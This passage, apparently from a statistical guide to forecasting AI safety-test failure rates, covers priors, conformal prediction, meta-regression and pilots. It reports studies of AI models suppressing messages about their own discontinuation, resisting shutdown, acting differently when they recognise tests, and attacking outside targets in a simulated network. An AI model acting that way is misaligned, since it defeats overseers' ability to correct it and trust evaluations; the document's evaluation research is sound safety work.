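| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.00 | 12.7 | 24,000 |

The half-Cauchy prior gives a 5% probability to values of τ above 12.7. If τ were 12.7 and the typical log-odds were −4, nearly three quarters of environments would have failure rates below 1% or above 99%, which is implausible for a real model. Such a prior is useful because its heavy tail lets the data easily outweigh it, although Röver and colleagues note that it also does less to rule out absurd values.

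Applied to the six invented environments, the three priors give these results:

| Prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | 95% prediction interval | One-sided 95% limit | Chance of a rate above 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.3% to 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.99 | 0.2% to 16% | 11% | 12% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.01 | 0.1% to 19% | 12% | 13% |

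The two wider priors give intervals similar to each other and to the non-Bayesian intervals, while the narrowest prior nearly halves the upper end of the interval.

The prior matters much more with three environments. Suppose the evaluator had tested only environments 1, 3 and 5, with failure rates of 0.4%, 1.2% and 4.0%. The usual formula gives an upper end above 99.9%. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 lowers it to about 9%, and the half-Cauchy prior lowers it to about 40%. Both are more useful than 99.9%, but the difference between them comes entirely from the prior.

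Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, as Röver and colleagues explain. Coverage is therefore too high when the true τ is small relative to the prior and too low when it is large. Seide and colleagues saw this in simulations with half-normal priors of scales 0.5 and 1. Bayesian intervals for the mean generally had better coverage than unadjusted non-Bayesian ones, but slightly worse coverage in some cases with very large variation, where an interval that is too narrow is worst for a deployer.

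### Do medical priors transfer?

The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 comes from medicine, where it is a standard choice for log odds ratios. In a widely used guide, a τ of 0.1 to 0.5 on the log odds ratio scale is "reasonable", 0.5 to 1 is "fairly high" and anything above 1 is "fairly extreme". Seide and colleagues also describe values of about 1 to 2 as unrealistically large.

A log odds ratio compares two groups within one trial, which removes most of the differences between hospitals. Suppose 5% of untreated patients die in one hospital and 20% in another, and a drug halves the odds of death in both. The log odds ratio is −0.69 in each hospital, so its τ is zero, but the log-odds of death without treatment differ by 1.6. A safety evaluation measures a failure rate, which is like the death rate without treatment, so its τ will usually be larger than that of a log odds ratio.

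The Paule-Mandel estimate for the six environments, 0.98, is also the 95th percentile of the scale-0.5 prior. Using that prior therefore assumes only a 5% chance of a spread at least this large and lowers the estimate of τ to 0.81, and no evidence from AI systems supports that assumption. The prior would be easier to defend for comparing two models in the same environments, because that comparison is also a log odds ratio.

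Turner and colleagues fitted priors to the many past meta-analyses in Cochrane's database. Röver and colleagues report that log-normal and similar distributions fitted such data best, though they compared only a few distributions. These priors have the same problem of scale, but the method would carry over well to AI if developers published enough evaluations to fit a prior.

### Priors from earlier models

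A developer could do this privately by estimating τ for each of its earlier models and using those estimates to build a prior for the next one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests a store of results that would supply priors for new evaluations. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for testing language models, lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified".

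It is hard to know when an informative prior is justified. In Gringras's sycophancy tests, the standard deviation of log-odds across scaffolds (τ) ranged from 0.07 for Mistral Large 2 to 0.59 for Llama 4 Maverick. The half-normal distribution that best fits the five models' values has a scale of 0.32 and puts the probability of a τ above 1 at only about 1 in 500. Used as a prior, this distribution would be far too confident for a sixth model, and even more so for deployments that also change the task and the users.

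A new model may also fail for new reasons. If it is the first in its family that can use email unsupervised, earlier estimates of τ contain no information about how much its behaviour depends on access to email. Developers can guard against this by mixing two priors, for example giving 80% of the weight to the prior from earlier models and 20% to a much wider one. If the new data conflict with the first prior, the estimate will then rely mostly on the wider one. Developers should be even more careful about reusing an earlier model's average failure rate, because that would make a less safe successor look safer than it did in its own tests.

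### Fitting the model with HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also publishes *HiBayES* as a Python package for analysing logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework. Their simplest model adds priors to the binomial-normal model described earlier, including a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on τ.

The software draws thousands of combinations of μ, τ and the θⱼ by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. By default it runs four separate walks, discards the first 2,000 steps of each, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The user then checks that the four walks give similar results. To make a prediction for a new environment, an evaluator would draw one θ_new from Normal(μ, τ²) for each sampled combination, using its values of μ and τ.

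The prior in this example is too narrow to use unchanged for such a prediction. It is a half-normal with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 0.2. But in the same example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 1.78 in log-odds. The standard deviation of the two log-odds is 1.26, more than 12 times the prior's scale.

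Luettgau and colleagues use the model to estimate and compare the two domains, and the prior barely distorts those estimates because each domain has more than 1,000 answers. It would badly distort a prediction for a third domain. By a rough calculation, the prior would hold τ down to about 0.35, and the 95% range for the third domain would be about 48% to 83%, which is almost exactly the interval between the first two. But if the three domains are exchangeable, the third has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the others.

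They recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting, which would reveal this problem. A half-normal with scale 1 is a more sensible starting point for failure rates in different environments, with the half-Cauchy result reported next to it. The evaluator should choose both priors before the first run.

The package's advantage is clearest when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on a test of AI agents. The hierarchical Bayesian model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. However, a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are accurate.

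### Using only the ranking

The alternative is to assume exchangeability but nothing about the shape of the distribution. By the argument in the first section, the new environment then has a 1/(K + 1) chance of having the highest true failure rate, which is 14% for six test environments. Reducing this chance to 5% requires 19 test environments, and reducing it to 1% requires 99. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, show that a two-sided range with error α needs at least 2/α − 1 values, so a 95% range requires 39 environments.

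Counting gives a 14% chance, slightly higher than the 8% to 13% that the Bayesian models gave for a rate above 6%, the highest in the tests. The figures measure slightly different things, since the 14% applies before any results are in and the Bayesian estimates use the observed rates.

The 14% is also an average over all the sets of six environments that the evaluator might have tested. For a particular set, the share of environments worse than the worst tested one could be much larger. The chance that this share exceeds s is (1 − s)^K, so with six tested environments there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 39%. To be 95% confident that the share is at most 5%, the evaluator needs to test 59 environments.

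These counts assume independent environments. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar test prompts and found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same were true of environments, a suite of 19 might contain the equivalent of as few as three or four independent environments.

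Evaluators rank measured failure rates rather than true ones. If the deployer runs the new environment the same number of times as each tested one and scores it the same way, the measured rates are exchangeable and the argument applies to them directly. It also works when the tests show no failures, without adding half a failure to the zero counts. For example, if seven environments are each run 1,000 times, the chance before testing that the first six show no failures and the seventh shows at least one is at most one in seven.

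If the errors are normal, the new environment's true rate will exceed the highest measured rate somewhat less often than 1/(K + 1), because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by chance. If all the true log-odds were equal, the chance would be only 1 in 64 with six environments. The effect is small in the example because the highest rate is based on 60 failures. But if the deployer runs only 50 tests in the new environment, its measured rate will vary more than the others did, and may exceed the highest of them more often than one time in seven.

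Ranking gives no information about how much worse the new environment might be. If its rate exceeds the 6% in the table, it could be 7% or 70%.

### Conformal prediction for several environments

Conformal prediction extends the ranking argument to more complicated data. It scores each past case by how badly a prediction missed, and sets the limit for the next case at a high percentile of those scores. The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, and runs from several environments are not exchangeable because runs in the same environment resemble each other.

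Dunn and colleagues' simplest solution is to pick one observation at random from each group. The K chosen values are then exchangeable with one observation from a new group, so the ranking rule applies. Repeating this many times and averaging the results makes the interval depend less on which observations are picked, but it doubles the guaranteed limit on the error rate. In their simulations, the actual coverage stayed close to the target. A method that averages the groups' distributions gave the narrowest intervals, but its coverage was too low when there were about 35 groups or fewer.

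*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every observation instead. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as giving each of the K tested groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its observations. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely bad score, which stands in for the new group. The 95% limit is the score below which 95% of the weight lies. With six groups, 14% of the weight is at infinity, so the limit is infinite. It becomes finite at 19 groups, the same number as before.

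These methods predict one new observation, not the failure rate of the new environment. When each run simply passes or fails and failures are rare, such a prediction is nearly useless, because predicting "no failure" every time is right about 98% of the time. The methods are more useful if each run gets a score for how harmful it was.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee closer to what a hospital needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its intervals cover at least a fraction 1 − α of cases in the new environment. With harm scores, for example, the method finds the score that 99% of runs stay below in each of the K tested environments, then ranks these K scores and takes a high one as the limit. The smallest possible δ is again 1/(K + 1).

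They tried this on electrodes that measure dopamine, treating each electrode as an environment and training on 5 of the 15. For any δ below 0.33, the method returned the whole possible range of 0 to 2,000, whatever α was. This fits the counting argument. One version of the method uses half of the environments to fit the predictor, and if that leaves two for setting the limit, δ can't be below 1/3.

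Even when the limit is finite, a single unusual environment may determine it for every new environment. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem by using a few labelled cases from the new environment, and equally small samples from the test environments, to estimate the scale of the errors in each. They divide the errors by that scale before ranking them, then multiply the result by the new environment's scale. This gives an ordinary new environment a narrower interval. A short pilot could do the same for harm scores, but if the test is pass-or-fail and the pilot has no failures, it doesn't provide a usable scale.

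Mallick and colleagues also use early observations from the new group, and they keep the coverage guarantee. Their method does not assume a normal distribution, but its other assumptions are strict. Groups must be exchangeable, observations within a group must be independent draws from one distribution, and the number of observations in a group must be unrelated to the outcomes in that group. An evaluator who adds runs wherever failures start to appear violates the last assumption.

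### When the log-odds are not normal

Some AI test results are direct evidence against a bell curve. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution that can peak at both 0% and 100%, fitted these data better than a binomial model without that extra variation. GAIA measures capability, but safety failures could cluster in the same way.

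Suppose a model fails in 30% of runs in the tenth of environments where it has access to a particular tool. In the other environments, its log-odds of failure are centred on −5 (a rate of 0.7%) with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random sample of six environments has a 53% chance of including none with the tool. An interval that assumes normally distributed log-odds then typically ends at about 3%, although the failure rate is 30% in a tenth of deployments. If one of the six environments has the tool, the interval runs from about 0.007% to about 72%. This range covers both groups of environments but is so wide that it is almost useless to the deployer, who would benefit more from knowing that the tool causes the failures.

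Skewness causes errors that are harder to notice. If the log-odds have a long upper tail, a symmetric interval's upper limit is too low at the dangerous end, and its lower limit is also too low at the safe end. These errors can offset each other, so average coverage can look fine in simulations.

Six environments are too few to show which shape is right. The next table compares three distributions fitted to the six rates: a beta distribution for the failure rates, and a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed t distribution with four degrees of freedom for the log-odds. Each entry is the failure rate that the stated share of environments would exceed if the fitted distribution were exactly right.

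| Fitted curve | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Normal | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| t with four degrees of freedom | 10% | 30% | 89% |

The three curves fit about equally well, with the six rates less than twice as probable under the best-fitting curve as under the worst. Their estimates are nearly the same for the worst environment in 20, but range from 14% to 89% for the worst in 1,000. A prior on τ doesn't resolve this difference, because τ describes the width of the distribution and the curves differ in the shape of its tail. Ranking doesn't resolve it either, because it doesn't estimate how far a rate could exceed the highest one tested.

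More runs in the same six environments would not help either, because information about the tail comes mainly from environments in the tail. An evaluator would have to test 299 randomly chosen environments to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%.

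## Using features of environments to narrow the prediction

A deployer usually knows some features of its environment. A hospital, for example, knows whether its assistant will be able to delete files without asking anyone. Meta-regression adds such features to the random-effects model, so exchangeability has to hold only for the differences between environments that these features don't explain.

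### The model and a small example

Röver and Friede (2022), in *Using the bayesmeta R package for Bayesian random-effects meta-regression*, keep the random-effects model's line for the measured log-odds and change only the line for the true log-odds. With one yes/no feature, that line becomes

θⱼ ~ Normal(β₀ + β₁xⱼ, τ²)

Here xⱼ is 1 if environment j has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The mean log-odds is β₀ without the feature and β₀ + β₁ with it. Each additional feature adds another term. The variance τ² now describes only the spread among environments with the same features, so it is smaller if the features explain some of the variation between environments.

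The prediction interval for a new environment with feature value x is

β̂₀ + β̂₁x ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the estimated mean for environments with that value. Estimating β₁ costs one degree of freedom, which leaves K − 3 where the usual formula has K − 2. Software such as metafor's *predict.rma* function returns the interval for any feature values the user chooses.

Suppose the model can delete files in environments 3, 5 and 6 of the invented data. The REML estimate of τ² falls from 0.93 to 0.61.

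| New environment | Median failure rate | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature ignored | 1.7% | 0.10% to 25% |
| Cannot delete files | 0.9% | 0.05% to 15% |
| Can delete files | 3.2% | 0.2% to 37% |

Although the feature explains a third of the variance, the two new intervals are centered differently but about as wide as the old one on the log-odds scale. This is because the multiplier t rises from 2.78 to 3.18 and each mean is now estimated from three environments instead of six. File deletion multiplies the odds of failure by an estimated 3.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 23, so it may have no effect.

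The same estimates would be more useful if they came from 20 environments, half of them with file deletion. If sampling error is negligible, the upper end would be 5% without file deletion and 16% with it, compared with 12% if the analyst ignored the feature.

Röver and Friede's first example has the same structure as the invented one. Six trials tested drugs that prevent children from rejecting a transplanted liver, four with one drug and two with another. The average log odds ratios were −1.28 and −2.31. The difference of about 1.0 has a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the trials don't establish which drug works better. The model assumes that τ² is the same for both drugs, so the group of four trials helps estimate the spread in the group of two. The table above relies on the same assumption, which would be wrong if file deletion made failure rates more variable as well as higher.

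### Why six environments can't support several features

Each feature uses up a degree of freedom. The last column of the next table gives the share of τ² that the features would have to explain for the interval to be no wider than without them. This calculation ignores sampling error and assumes the target resembles a typical tested environment.

| Features | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Share of τ² to break even |
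| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2.8 | |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.3 | 68% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 97% |

The formula has no degrees of freedom left with four features, and with five the regression generally fits all six log-odds exactly, even if the features are irrelevant.

Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and repeats the usual advice to have at least ten for each feature, or more if the feature is unevenly spread. Published meta-regressions often have problems of this kind. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* examined 81 such meta-analyses and counted overfitting only when there were fewer than five trials per feature. By that lenient standard, six environments would be enough for one feature but not for two.

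Describing environments by several features also produces combinations that nobody has tested. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, used four trials of two antidepressants to predict how the drugs would compare for patients in another health system. Their method requires that every patient profile in the new setting could also have occurred in the trials. If a hospital's assistant can delete files and works without human review, and no tested environment combines the two, the regression adds their separate effects, and the data can't show whether that is right.

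### Features chosen after the results

An evaluator who looks at the failure rates before choosing a feature can get a much narrower interval. Suppose they notice that environments 4, 5 and 6 have long instructions and the other three have short ones. With this feature, τ² falls to 0.24, the p-value for the difference between the two groups is 0.03, and the upper end of the prediction interval for a new environment with short instructions is 5% instead of 25%.

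That precision is false, because the evaluator picked the feature after seeing that it separated the three safest environments from the three most dangerous. Some feature will often do this by chance. If an evaluator checks 20 irrelevant yes/no features, each as likely to be present as absent in any environment, there is a 47% chance that at least one produces exactly this split.

In 2002, Thompson and Higgins called such data dredging the main pitfall of meta-regression and argued that the only way to avoid it is to specify the features in advance. In 2004, Higgins and Thompson found that standard methods produce far too many false positives when there are few studies, many features and true effects that vary. They recommended a permutation test, which shuffles the feature's values among the studies and counts how often the resulting association is at least as strong as the real one.

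There are 20 ways to assign long instructions to three of the six environments. The real assignment and its mirror image are the two most extreme, so the permutation p-value is 2/20, or 10%. That is the lowest possible p-value for a three-three split. The lowest for any yes/no feature in six environments is 1/15, about 7%, so the test cannot reach the conventional 5% level. The 10% figure is also not adjusted for the other features the evaluator looked at.

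Naming the feature in advance doesn't show that it causes the failures. Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants, which may go better when the sibling who donates is younger. The recipient's age is probably what matters, and siblings tend to be close in age. The donor's age could still predict results well for ordinary pairs of siblings, but a doctor who picked a younger donor for the same patient would gain little. Likewise, the ability to delete files might predict failures only because evaluators give it to models in long, complicated tasks. A hospital that gives its assistant such tasks could use the prediction, but removing the assistant's ability to delete files might not make it safer.

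### Changing the features inside each environment

Cochrane considers differences observed within studies more reliable than differences between them. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes comparisons within a single study. It tested 23 models in 11 environments based on six scenarios. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a spam filter can label a security alert as spam.

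The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would serve a model that was pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the model's instructions state a goal
- whether the humans' goals conflict with the model's
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the model
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its effect
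- whether the model's reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, the amount of irrelevant content, and the date.

For every run, the software chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others. Runs with and without a goal conflict therefore don't differ systematically in any other factor, so comparing them measures the effect of the conflict itself. A language model classified 21% of the 628,653 runs as containing unsanctioned behaviour.

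A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted with the institute's HiBayES package, then estimated the effects:

log-odds = b(M,E) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The intercept b(M,E) is a separate baseline for each pair of model M and environment E. Each c is the amount a factor's value adds to the log-odds. A regression that covers several models or environments uses the same values of c for all of them.

### Which effects were consistent

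The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflicts, explicit instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5 for a goal instruction or a goal conflict. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour.

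To see whether the effects held across settings, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted 253 regressions, one for each pair of model and environment. When goal instructions or goal conflicts had a large effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The effects of threats and private reasoning were less consistent. Those of human review and the efficacy of the action were even less consistent, and were large less often.

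The 92% is good evidence about the direction of a factor's effect, but it excludes pairs in which the factor had no clear effect. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, which was much less stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis without four environments in which the "unsanctioned" behaviour might be well-intentioned, the directions were about as consistent as before, but the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

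One of the four explains much of the change. In it, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which might be what a careful assistant should do.

Some effects also depend on who made the model. More irrelevant content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. A forecaster can't assume that an effect measured on one company's model applies to another's.

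### What the study gives a forecaster

The regression can predict how changing a tested environment will affect a model's failure rate. For example, if a model fails in 2% of runs and the deployer then introduces a goal conflict, which multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5, the predicted failure rate rises to about 3%.

The regression can't predict the baseline in a new environment. It estimates the intercepts separately and doesn't treat them as draws from a common distribution, so it doesn't estimate a τ² for them. The only basis for predicting the intercept of a twelfth environment is the prior that the researchers chose for every intercept, Normal(−3, 3). If the 3 is a standard deviation, 95% of that prior covers failure rates from 0.01% to 95%.

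The baselines in the study differ enormously. GPT-5 had no failures in ten of the environments, over 5,309 runs. In the eleventh, where the task was to compile a review and flag an incorrect automated decision, it failed in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%. An evaluator who had built only the first ten and pooled the runs would have put the upper limit at about 0.06%. (The researchers note that some failures in the eleventh environment may come from confusion about the task.)

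A few models failed at least once in every environment, so the spread of their log-odds can be calculated from the published counts. The standard deviation is about 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, well above the τ of 1 in the invented example. These are rough estimates of τ, because the environments test different behaviours and several are variants of one scenario. But with a spread this large, knowing about a typical factor would do little to narrow the prediction. A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and is present in half of all environments adds only 0.04 to the variance in log-odds between environments, less than 2% of the total for either model.

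Details that exist in only one environment can matter more than the 12 standard factors. The strictness of the instructions about escalating a problem had a large effect in one environment, as did whether a security alert sounded theatrical in another. For the few pairs of model and environment that the researchers checked, a regression that included such details explained on average about half of the variation that any function of the settings could explain. The standard factors alone often explained much less. A hospital can't look up the effect of such a detail if no tested environment contains it.

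Järviniemi and colleagues describe a more principled statistical model, in which an AI model's sensitivity to each factor varies across environments around a typical value, but they say it would need many more environments than they could build. Giving the baselines a common distribution too would turn the regression into a random-effects model and produce a prediction interval for a new environment. Other researchers could try this with the code and transcripts the institute has released, but the interval would still be wide because there are only 11 environments from six scenarios.

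### Relative and absolute rates

The baseline is missing because Järviniemi and colleagues chose to study relative rates, meaning how much the behaviour changes when a factor changes. They chose relative rates because they want to know why models misbehave, and they give two examples of explanations that an absolute rate can't distinguish.

When a model resists being shut down in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke resistance, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself. Or the researchers may have found a prompt that manipulates it, as they could for almost any behaviour. Removing the threat to the model and measuring how its behaviour changes helps to distinguish these explanations.

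The other example is a newly trained model that interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessor. The new model may care less about its own survival, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the threat doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. A more direct test of self-preservation is to compare cases where interference would work with cases where it wouldn't.

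They also measure changes as odds ratios instead of percentage points, for the same reasons that favour the log-odds scale.

These are good reasons for someone trying to explain behaviour, and a correct explanation could eventually improve forecasts for unfamiliar settings. But a hospital deciding whether to deploy still needs the absolute rate, because multiplying the odds of failure by 1.5 adds about 2 failures per 1,000 runs in environment 1 and about 27 in environment 6. Järviniemi and colleagues allow for studying relative rates in addition to absolute ones.

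### Circular analysis

Relative rates can also mislead when researchers design an environment to produce the result they then measure. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They explain how this can make an analysis circular. For example, a researcher writes a scenario in which the model faces replacement, sees no failures, and rewrites it until failures appear. The researcher then removes the threat, sees fewer failures, and concludes that the model was protecting itself. But the failure rate would probably have dropped after almost any change, because the researcher had tuned the scenario to produce failures with the threat in it.

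Chance alone can cause a drop like this. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings in 50 runs each, and the true failure rate is 2% for all of them. The worst-looking wording will usually show three or four failures, or 6% to 8%. If the researcher then removed an irrelevant threat and ran the test again, the rate would fall to about 2%, and the threat would seem to have at least tripled the failure rate. Fresh runs of the chosen wording would reveal this mistake, but they would not help if the wording does cause failures, but only in combination with the threat it was written for.

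To reduce bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Some bias may remain, because they more often drew combinations that they expected to cause failures. For example, goal conflicts appeared in 75% of runs. The researchers think this bias is too small to be a major limitation.

The precautions make the comparisons between factors more reliable, but they don't make the environments typical of real use. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings, and the models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which adds to the uncertainty. The 21% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often these models misbehave in deployment.

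### A pilot in the target environment

A deployer who can test its own setting, even briefly, doesn't have to rely entirely on other environments. Suppose the hospital runs the model 100 times on its own tasks and sees 5 failures. The measured log-odds is y = −2.94, with v = 0.21. The random-effects model combines this with the six tested environments by pulling y towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

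θ̂ = Bμ̂ + (1 − B)y, where B = v/(v + τ²)

B is the share of weight that goes to the mean. It is large when the pilot is small or when environments are much alike. van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend this formula for the variance of the result:

vτ²/(v + τ²) + B² × SE²

Here SE is the standard error of μ̂, and the second term allows for the uncertainty in the mean.

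With τ² kept at 0.93, B is 0.18, so the pilot gets 82% of the weight. The mean of all seven environments is −3.89, and the combined estimate is 0.18 × (−3.89) + 0.82 × (−2.94) = −3.12, or 4.2%. The variance is 0.177, and the normal multiplier of 1.96 then gives the last row of the table.

| Data used | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six other environments | 1.7% | 0.10% to 25% |
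| Pilot of 100 runs | 5.0% | 2.1% to 11% |
| Both | 4.2% | 1.9% to 9.2% |

The pilot provides nearly all the information about the hospital's failure rate. On the log-odds scale, the prediction from the six environments has a variance of 1.10, about the same as the measurement from a pilot with a single failure. The 6,000 runs elsewhere are about as informative as 50 runs in the hospital, if the hospital's true rate is typical.

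The other environments help more when the pilot has no failures. If none of 100 pilot runs fail, an exact calculation from the pilot alone gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.0% on the failure rate. Combining the pilot result with the prediction from the six environments lowers that limit to about 2%. Before the pilot, the limit was 14%.

An evaluator can combine features with a pilot by shrinking the pilot's failure rate towards the mean for environments of the same kind. Once the hospital has its own data, knowing that its assistant can delete files hardly matters. It changes the estimate after 5 failures from 4.2% to 4.6%.

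These calculations assume that the pilot resembles the hospital's later use. If the pilot's 100 runs come from ten prompts, v is larger than 0.21, so the interval should be wider.

Shrinkage can also produce intervals that miss the true value too often. In simulations with 5, 20 and 80 studies, van Aert and colleagues found that this happened when τ² was small but not negligible. Coverage was worse for the study with the largest true effect, whose estimate the method tends to pull down towards the average. In safety testing, that study corresponds to the most dangerous environment. Van Aert and colleagues advise showing the shrunken estimate only alongside the original measurement, so a hospital with 5 failures in 100 runs should also report the pilot's own interval of 2.1% to 11%.

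## When deployment differs from the tests, and how to check forecasts

All the prediction intervals so far assume exchangeability, at least after accounting for known features. But people often have reason to expect deployment to be safer or less safe than the tests, because they know how the evaluator chose the tests or how deployment will differ from them.

### How exchangeability fails

Evaluators often pick environments because models fail in them, and some keep adjusting a scenario until a failure appears. One of OpenAI's regular tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that error rates on this test don't represent average use.

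Rates of unsafe responses can differ greatly between tests and deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates on challenging prompts and in ordinary use. For harassment, the rate was 21% on the challenging prompts and 0.06% in ordinary use, about 330 times lower. For sexual content, it was about 60 times lower in ordinary use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test showed a rate of 0.0%, while ordinary use produced 11 cases per 100,000 responses. Because the gap varies so much by category, no single correction factor would turn these test results into deployment rates.

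Use also changes over time, as people bring new tasks to a more capable model and developers update its standing instructions. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the instructions explain some of this variation.

New tools are a further problem, because a test can't show what a model does with a tool it lacks during the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests made up of questions about what a model would do in a described situation. In their example, a short prompt includes the fact that the model's company will replace it tomorrow and the question of whether it would copy itself. A deployed agent would have to work out the same facts from a stream of chat messages, emails and files, most of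 them about unrelated matters such as lunch or fire safety. It could also take many actions that the questionnaire doesn't list. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that it is still an open empirical question whether answers carry over to agents.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured success by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

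Smaller models have some of this ability too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that, in all six, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

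One estimate of how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is small. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that when Qwen 3 32B remarked in its reasoning that it was probably in a safety test, it refused requests about 4 percentage points more often than when the researchers cut the remark and let it continue from there. At refusal rates of 70% to 75%, that raises the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.2. The paper cautions against treating the difference as causal, because the two sets of continuations probably differ in other ways.

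A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

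Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, ran a different set of tests. In 41% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### Adding a shift to the model

All of these failures can move the average log-odds in deployment away from the average in the tests. The simplest way to represent this is to add a shift δ (delta) to the mean for the new environment:

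θ_new ~ Normal(μ + δ, τ²)

A positive δ means deployment is less safe than the tests. A δ of 0.69 doubles the odds of failure and a δ of −0.69 halves them.

The shift moves both ends of the prediction interval by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The table applies this shift to the six invented environments, using the REML estimate of τ² and K − 2 degrees of freedom.

| Odds in deployment | Median rate | 95% prediction interval | One-sided 95% limit | Chance of a rate above 5% |
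| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half those in the tests | 0.9% | 0.05% to 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Same as in the tests | 1.7% | 0.10% to 25% | 14% | 18% |
| Twice | 3.4% | 0.2% to 40% | 25% | 36% |
| Ten times | 15% | 1% to 77% | 62% | 84% |

Estimates of τ² can't reveal δ, because every estimator uses the differences between the measured log-odds, and those differences stay the same if all the tests are too safe by the same amount. Increasing the number of test environments to 600 would give a very precise estimate of μ but still no information about δ, because the results depend only on μ and τ².

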